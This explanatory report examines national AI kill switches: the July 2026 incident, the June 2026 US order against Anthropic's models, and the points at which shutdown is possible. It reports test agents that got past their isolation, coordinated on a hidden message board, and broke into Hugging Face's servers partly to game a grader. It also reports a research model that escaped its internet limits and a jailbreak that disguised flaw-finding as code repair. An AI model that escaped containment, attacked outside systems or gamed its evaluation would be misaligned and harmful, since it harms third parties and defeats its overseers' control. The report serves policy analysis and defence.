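# National AI kill switches: public safety and geopolitical coercion

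## What a national AI kill switch is, and why it is disputed

A national AI kill switch is a government's power to have an AI system restricted, suspended or shut down quickly in an emergency. The technical part is a means of stopping the system, such as a command that closes user accounts or a procedure for halting servers. The legal part is a shutdown order, a binding instruction from the government to whoever holds those controls. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji) compares the idea to the emergency systems of refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. It adds that someone other than the AI's developer or owner may have technical control of the switch.

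Officials would rarely operate a kill switch themselves. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under a US bill of July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security would give the order and the company would carry it out. The department would have no access to developers' servers and no switch of its own.

People dispute the power because an order that stops a dangerous model also cuts off everyone who relied on it, many of them abroad. The government can then ask for something in return for restoring the service.

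### How a model reaches its users

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, is in practice a very large set of numbers called weights, which set how strongly the many small processing units inside the model act on one another. Developers find good values for the weights through training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model to produce an answer or an action is called inference. It requires the weights and enough computing power, and anyone who has both can do it.

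Who controls a model depends on how its developer releases it. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, and users reach it online through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests). Every request passes through machines the provider controls, so the provider can cut off one account or all of them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Nobody can recall those copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks spread across borders irreversibly after release and the safeguards are fairly easy to remove. A shutdown order to the developer of an open-weight model would affect only the copies the developer runs.

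A national kill switch has the greatest effect on hosted models, which come from few places. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. US institutions contributed to 50 of them, Chinese institutions to 30 and South Korean institutions to five. Three companies (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) account for 42. The most common form of release was API access, used for 45 models. The list is hand-picked and incomplete, but spending and computing power are similarly concentrated. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US output. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance as of May 2025, and China had 15%.

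Most countries cannot match that quickly, so their companies and public services rent what they cannot build. This creates a chokepoint, a point in a network that many depend on, few control and none can quickly replace. The government with legal authority over the provider also has some leverage over the provider's customers, wherever they are.

### Company switches, licences and bans

Three other ways of restraining AI are easy to confuse with a national kill switch. The most similar is a company's own off switch. When OpenAI's monitoring flags an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools), staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A national switch would mostly use the same machinery, but the government would decide when to use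 it, and a company that ignored a shutdown order would be breaking the law. This matters when a company doubts the danger or would lose too much money by stopping, and when the trouble involves several companies at once. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that, without a national switch, a regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency would have no ready way to stop them all.

Under pre-release licensing, a developer may not offer a model to the public until a regulator has examined and approved it, so a refusal affects no existing users. A shutdown order stops a service that customers have already built their work around. It is therefore more disruptive, and more effective for putting pressure on people.

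A ban on development forbids building some class of system, whether or not anything has gone wrong. ControlAI asks for a similar measure alongside its kill switch, a standing cap on computing power that would halt the riskiest work. These categories overlap. If a government never lifts a shutdown order, it has banned that model, and a licence that a regulator can revoke overnight is also a kill switch.

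### The July 2026 incident

Much of the recent argument for a national switch starts from a single episode in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without some of the safeguards it puts on public products.

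OpenAI intended the agents to have no open internet access and those on different tasks to work separately, but both barriers had already failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the failure to training runs in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server for software packages and then used it to fetch web pages. In early July this traffic brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the notes, and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

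On 10 July one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, exposed on the public internet. The agents were looking for ExploitGym's answers, which they assumed Hugging Face held. Within a day they were using previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on its servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, from the company's technical account, that they reached 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

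Most of the agents already had the answers, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test's grader would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

The incident was disclosed in stages. Hugging Face detected the intruder, shut it out and went public on 16 July without knowing whose AI it was. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day, linked them to the intrusion on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July. Its first statement called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026), and it later added that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. It published a full account on 26 August. According to the company, no customer data was affected,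 but one of its teams had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, and the people who handled the July outage had not learned how significant this was. By the time the full account appeared, Anthropic and Meta had both said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

The investigation of the break-in bears on the dispute as much as the break-in itself. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff needed an AI model to read more than 17,000 logged events. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have such a model ready beforehand. The providers meant the company no harm, but their decisions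 still determined whether it could use their models in an emergency.

The incident showed that capable agents can harm outsiders without human direction, which used to be speculative, and that a leading company was late to notice. Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer adequately constrain what an AI system does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) follows the International AI Safety Report in reserving the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The incident did not meet that narrower definition, because OpenAI regained control by stopping its own test runs. A government shutdown order would have come no sooner, since until 20 July nobody outside OpenAI could have identified the company responsible. The incident is good evidence for monitoring and a duty to report. It supports a power to compel a shutdown only by extension to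 a future case in which the company at fault cannot or does not want to stop its system.

On 23 July two members of the US House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. They argued in a statement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that no law requires developers to keep a working means of intervening when a system behaves dangerously. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that a month earlier the Commerce Department, worried about the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models, had resorted to an export control (a legal limit on passing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons), and that access ended up suspended for every user. Lieu's office also called this use of export law awkward and wanted a power designed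 for the purpose.

The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped 13 July, three days before anyone announced a breach, so Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) is not quite fair in describing the bill as a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The more serious criticism in the same article comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who doubts that the government could use such a law fast enough to stop an intrusion and thinks it "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". By September the bill had stalled, and The Indian Express (2026) was listing among the unsolved problems who controls a kill switch and when they may use it.

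### When a shutdown order is coercion

The misuse of a kill switch that most concerns other countries is coercion, but the ordinary definition of that word is too broad to be useful here. Kiener's *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. By that standard, every enforceable law is coercive, and so is every shutdown order backed by a fine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Hobbes, Locke and Kant all thought that a state must be able to coerce people to protect them from one another.

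The dispute over kill switches is specifically about threatening or imposing a loss to make another party change its conduct on some other matter.

- The loss is tied to a demand. Whoever suffers it can end it, or avoid it, by giving in.
- The demand is unrelated to the danger. Meeting it would make the model no safer.

Coercion requires both a demand and a loss used as leverage to get it met. "Repair the fault and you may switch the model back on" is a demand, but meeting it removes the danger. A foreign clinic that loses its software because the underlying model has become unsafe suffers a loss, perhaps a serious one, but nobody is asking the clinic for anything. The demand may go unspoken if both sides know what it is. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt once added a condition, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, that the victim depends on the coercer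 to meet some need and the coercer exploits this. Where a few providers serve most of the world, that dependence exists before any official thinks of exploiting it.

Three hypothetical orders illustrate the marks. In the first, agents running on a hosted model are attacking hospital networks, and the provider's home government orders it to stop all inference until it has fixed the flaw that made the attacks possible. Users in forty countries lose the service. The order may be too broad or too slow, but it isn't coercion, because the only condition for lifting it is that the attacks can't resume.

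Suppose two countries are in a dispute over tariffs, and one orders its AI companies to block all users in the other until the tariffs come down. The model works properly and remains available to everyone else. Both marks are clearly present, even if the government calls the order a security measure.

The last order begins like the one that protected the hospitals. The danger is real, the evidence is good, and the model is shut down everywhere. A week later engineers repair the fault, and service returns in every country but one. Officials let it be known that the order will stay in force there until that country's government signs a trade concession. The order's legal text and signature are the same as on the first day, but it has become coercive because the condition for lifting it has changed. Locke gave a similar example, in which an officer has a valid warrant to seize a man in the street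 but may be resisted as a robber if he breaks into the man's house to serve it.

A shutdown order that serves safety and coercion at the same time can be worse than one that changes from the first purpose to the second. If the repair is only partly tested, officials have an honest reason to wait, but they may also want the concession. An outsider who cannot see the test results can't tell how much of the delay is due to each. The second mark, whether the demand is related to the danger, is also open to argument. A government might demand that a customer country stop buying a rival's chips, arguing that the rival could use the access to steal model weights. Somebody has to decide whether that demand is related to the danger, and if the official who made it decides, the mark restrains very little.

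So an order that is justified on its first day may not be justified on its thirtieth. It therefore matters which facts must hold for an order to be issued and to stay in force (the trigger), who decides whether they hold (the decision-maker), and who can end the order against the decision-maker's wishes, and how soon (the review). What trigger, decision-maker and review would let a national kill switch protect the public but make it useless for any other purpose?

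## The June 2026 order that took two models offline worldwide

The United States used a power of this kind on 12 June 2026, before Congress had written any law for the purpose. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a letter about foreigners and export licences, and within five hours two of its models were unavailable worldwide. The department withdrew the order eighteen days later. Most of the correspondence has since reached the press, but the government's technical assessment of the danger, which is central to the dispute, remains unpublished.

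### From a jailbreak to a letter

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. The project lets selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic had reason to separate the two. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), an earlier Mythos model, released to Glasswing partners in April, could find unknown software flaws and link them into complete attacks without human help, and the company had repeatedly called models of that class too dangerous for general release.

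Within days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fable refused to look for security flaws in a piece of software but complied when the researchers presented much the same work as routine repair. Fable had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could use repair requests to find them too.

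Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. Herrera and Nolan report that the officials referred Jassy to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that the two spoke that day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies' models, were a worry. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later denied to a House committee that the order was based on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation, but would not confirm or deny that Jassy had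 raised concerns.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at the company said it got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. These accounts can be reconciled, because Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial and kept the models running, which officials took as a refusal. It remains unclear how much warning the company had before the 90 minutes began.

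According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Its central sentence, printed in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

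The letter did not formally restrict American users. Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It already blocked users in adversary countries, but blocking by country can't distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American there. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline, while Anthropic's other models kept running. The worldwide shutdown resulted from the order's breadth and Anthropic's lack of a narrower way to comply. It is unlikely to have surprised officials, who had demanded that same afternoon that both models be taken down for everyone.

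### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff talked to officials almost every day afterwards and met them at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked what criteria the department would use to lift the restriction and who in the administration would decide. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

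The first relaxation came on 26 June and applied only to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the model's licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, Reddie (2026) noted. Lutnick did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported.

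On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. The statement, carried in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users, and said that exporting them no longer needed a licence. The controls had lasted 18 days, which Bove (2026) rounds to "two weeks" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Although the licence requirement had gone for everyone, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government over access for the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

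The withdrawal had conditions. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman quote Lutnick as reserving the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane criticises Lutnick for setting no criteria for bringing the controls back and offering no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm was not neutral, since it had represented a customer that sued over the order, but its criticism is easy to check against the quoted text.

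Anthropic's own list of promises is longer. The company promises to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, set aside computing power for government research, and share its threat reports with the government before publishing them. It has not said which of these Commerce required. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

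### An export law applied to a hosted model

Lutnick's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through detailed regulations. A new general control would ordinarily go through public rulemaking, in which the department publishes a proposal and takes comments. The bureau can bypass that process with an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that a certain export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately.

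Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually sales to particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce does not need their approval to issue an "is informed" letter. Kessler confirmed to the House committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review.

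Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The first is a regulation that lets Commerce issue a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section before. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the section's interagency and public notice steps.

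Lutnick named a risk but offered no facts to show that it was present. Reuters reported a fear that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models, and Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, so both reports can be right. Mayer Brown thinks the public record on the models' hacking abilities does provide evidence of that risk, but it still calls a licence requirement for every foreign person on earth unprecedented on these grounds.

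The ban covered foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, since people can take technical knowledge abroad with them. For example, explaining a controlled chip design to a visiting French engineer counts as exporting it to France. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

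It is much less clear whether using a hosted model is an export at all. The user sends and receives text, and the weights never leave the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably does not qualify. A deemed export requires a "release", and under a 2016 BIS rule, potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. The regulations even exclude executable software, although an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. BIS also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website in June.

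Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that access gradually gives away a model's capability through distillation, in which a rival developer puts a huge number of questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of this. But executable software can also be laboriously reconstructed, and the regulations do not count that as a release.

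The better reply is that the answers themselves may be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) points out that an answer that helps someone build tools for a cyberattack might meet that definition, and the user plainly receives the answer. But this would support blocking only dangerous answers. To block every foreigner from every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not hold back the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

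US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control "remote access" as well as exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of a controlled item located elsewhere, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, mainly to stop foreign adversaries from using restricted American technology through cloud services, as CM Trade Law (2026) reported.

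Critics of the June order ask why the House would vote to create a power that Commerce already had. The vote suggests that Commerce lacked the power, but legislators also pass laws to remove doubt, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as clarifying the bureau's authority. When BIS next dealt with remote use, it did not rely on the legal theory behind the June order. It regulated the shipment of chips, which is undisputedly an export. Its rule of 16 November, described in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), restricts shipments of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese and certain other companies.

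The Senate had still not passed the bill in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists the three export bills that congressional leaders cleared for the annual defence package in early December, and this one is not among them. If passed, it would resolve much of the legal doubt in the government's favour and add little restraint. Commerce would have to keep two committees informed about planned regulations on remote access but would not need their approval, and the requirement might not cover a private letter to one company, which is arguably not a regulation.

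No court has ruled on whether the order was legal either. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a start-up that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's powers. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

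### How serious the danger was

Officials judged the danger by what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic judged it by what the jailbreak had actually got out of Fable 5.

Nobody disputes that the underlying model is highly capable. Kahn notes that a Mythos model was the first to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Three days after the public version was released, the government knew that a simple change of wording could get past one of that version's safeguards. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that rival models did not raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view,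 it matters little that other models could produce the same outputs, because the concern was what else the safeguards might let through. An official who had just heard the same warning from half a dozen companies had some reason not to wait.

Anthropic responded by testing less capable models, and several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found according to Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says it sets the classifiers to block many requests it considers harmless, as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak unlocked only requests within that margin. After thousands of hours of testing before the launch, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks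 a whole range of dangerous abilities.

These claims come from Anthropic, a party to the dispute that was preparing to sell shares to the public and ran the comparisons itself. Its account also became less favorable to the company over time. On 12 June it mentioned a few minor flaws that were already known, and it described the exploit code in its post of 30 June. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in Amazon's report, but according to Kahn, Anthropic had asked her to review the report. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. The letter is better evidence about rival models, which people in their field use for this sort of work, than about what Amazon had found.

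Anthropic's best support comes from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. When the House committee asked who had analysed the risk, Kessler named the same centre. If Anthropic reports its view correctly, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department treated as inadequate. That doesn't quite refute the government, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw that needs fixing.

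Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique within weeks, so the government's demand for a fix was not absurd. But the extra false alarms suggest that Moussouris was right about the harm to defenders.

On the published evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers little that they could not get elsewhere, and a worldwide shutdown was out of proportion to it. The jailbreak also cannot explain why the order included Mythos 5. That model already had fewer safeguards and went only to chosen partners, so the risk lay in who those partners were, which had worried officials for weeks. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model and then learned that Anthropic had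 added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported concerns. Amazon's report may have settled the timing of an order that parts of the government already wanted.

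### Whether the order was coercion

The order clearly had the first mark of coercion, a loss tied to a demand, in this case on Anthropic. Officials told the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and Sacks said publicly that the controls should end once it had fixed the flaw. That demand lacks the second mark, because meeting it would make the model safer. The commitments of 30 June are harder to classify. Reporting malicious activity is clearly related to the danger. Protocols for future models also concern safety, but they go well beyond one faulty safeguard, and the exact terms remain private.

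There are reasons to suspect that the order had other motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a quarrel over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right. An unnamed source complained to Axios that the company had turned to Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". Reuters relayed a report in which a US official said that other AI firms were unlikely to face similar restrictions. This is evidence of hostility, but none of the published accounts describes a demand that Anthropic give way on the Pentagon's contract or on anything else unrelated to the models' safety. Without such a demand, the order was at most selective punishment.

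The answer is clearer for foreign governments. The order imposed a loss on their countries but did not coerce them. The quoted parts of the letters of 12, 26 and 30 June contain no demand on another country, no official is on record as making one, and no sign of an unspoken demand has come to light. America's allies lost the models along with everyone else and could make no concession to get them back.

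The order may still have been aimed at foreigners. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* interprets the episode as the US government asserting control over AI and restricting other countries' access to it. The details support this interpretation for Mythos 5. Lutnick said he feared foreign military intelligence, the trouble over the Glasswing list was about a foreign company, and American organisations got the model back first.

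Fable 5, the public model, looks different, because the order's focus on foreigners was mostly a legal means of taking it offline. The jailbreak worked equally well for American criminals, who would have kept their access if Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written. Someone worried mainly about Chinese spies would also have had little reason to shut out Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed for the repair. On Friday afternoon, officials had asked Anthropic to take both models down for everyone. They turned to export law, which applies only when a transaction involves a foreigner, after the company kept the models running.

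### What the order made possible

Whatever their aims, officials learned in June how much power they had. Within a day and a half of Jassy's conversation with Bessent, one cabinet secretary had removed a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The secretary did this through a private letter with no published evidence and no end date, relying on a legal theory that no court had examined, and later also decided when the danger had passed.

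Other companies took notice of the letter. Ten days before it, the president had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. One person familiar with the matter had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". In July, Kessler told Congress that developers who stayed outside the scheme now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

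The annex to the second letter matters most for other countries. After switching a model off for everyone, the department used the annex to switch it back on for a list of named organisations. Such a list need not be limited to American infrastructure companies. The department could just as easily include organisations from one friendly country, leave out those from another, and attach a demand.

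Foreign users had some protection in June because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. American customers lost the models too and complained, and Rozenshtein observed that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole US industry, so the government had its own reasons to end the ban soon. If providers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off a single country without affecting American customers, and much of the pressure to end it would disappear.

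## What can be switched off: accounts, models, data centres, power and chips

The June order took effect only at the service through which Anthropic's customers reached two models. A government could also act on user accounts, data centres, network links, electricity or chips, since an AI system depends on all of these and a different party often controls each.

Feldgoise and colleagues sort these points into levels, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", whoever has the technical means to carry out a shutdown there. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or cut the links between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

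What to switch off depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a public model through an ordinary account, the provider can close the account. If an agent has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing, several companies may have to take broader measures together. Officials would first have to find out where the trouble is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and then check afterwards that it had worked. In July 2026, for more than a week, nobody outside OpenAI could have told them where the trouble was coming from.

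Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, put the options in order as a ladder with six rungs:

1. Detection and monitoring, by the developer or the company that deploys the model.
2. Voluntary disconnection from the network, or revoking credentials, by the developer or cloud provider.
3. Shutting down the model, by the developer.
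4. Shutting down the facility, by the data centre operator.
5. Compelled disconnection from the network, by the companies that carry the facility's traffic.
6. Disconnection from the electrical grid, by a utility, the grid operator or the government.

Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly measure. A sufficiently capable system might thwart any of these steps, so responders may need to take several at once. The sequence does not include disabling chips remotely, an idea that comes mainly from export control.

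### Accounts and credentials

A provider can close an account almost at once, or revoke a credential such as the key that lets a customer's software send requests, without affecting other customers. Businesses that run agents can also have their own switch. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that halts a single request, one agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. But ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

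Revoking access stops only activity that someone has noticed and traced to an account, and the operator may not have a complete list of the credentials to revoke. Even noticing the activity is hard. Anthropic ran the monitoring for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, ten times on 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight.

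A provider can cut off accounts in any country it serves, and it can choose which customers to cut off. In June Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, but it already blocked some countries, and an order based on location could have made it block one more without affecting American customers. So the wording of the order was largely what protected foreign users in June. Individuals can sometimes hide their location, but a foreign bank or health service with a contract and a billing address can't easily do so.

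### The hosted model

The provider can also stop the model itself by refusing to run inference. OpenAI has built a system that can do this for individual jobs on its research servers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

In the mechanism described by Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*, every research job gets an identification number, which it sends with each request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system marks it as terminated in Control Room, and the engine then rejects the job's requests, whatever the job's own code does. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the engine briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, the engine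 rejects all requests from all jobs.

An incident in September showed why OpenAI needed a kill switch. A research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as staff had expected it to. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

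The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring system decides to stop a job. In July, eight days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's first alarm, and a faster switch would have saved almost none of that time.

Control Room covers research work, not the public service. OpenAI says its public models run on more centralised servers, where it already has ways to take a model down. Anthropic needed less than five hours in June, including time to read the letter and work out how to comply.

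Taking down a whole public model is much more disruptive than stopping one job. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they tend to depend on the same few frontier models and have less money for alternatives.

A provider can switch off only the copies of a model that it runs, and other copies may exist even when the weights are secret. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses its weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model and runs it on rented machines. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the running system, so the developer could not switch it off if it got out of control. The firm might be able to, but someone would first have to find the firm.

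### Data centres and network links

A data centre operator can shut down machines regardless of which model they run. The operator may be the developer, a cloud company, or a colocation firm, which rents out space and power to many customers in one building. An operator who is willing and knows which machines to stop can act quickly, but compelling an unwilling one may require a court order, which takes time. Some operators may be unreachable or compromised. Closing a whole colocation building would also shut down the machines of tenants unconnected to the incident.

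The data centre running a model can be hard to find. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many smaller, less visible sites could run a model that only a few huge ones could have trained. A service may also be spread across many machines and several sites, which is why Axios says there is no single plug to pull. This makes closing data centres less effective as a weapon against a foreign country too. If a government closes one, the provider can often move the work to another, and foreign customers get a slower service.

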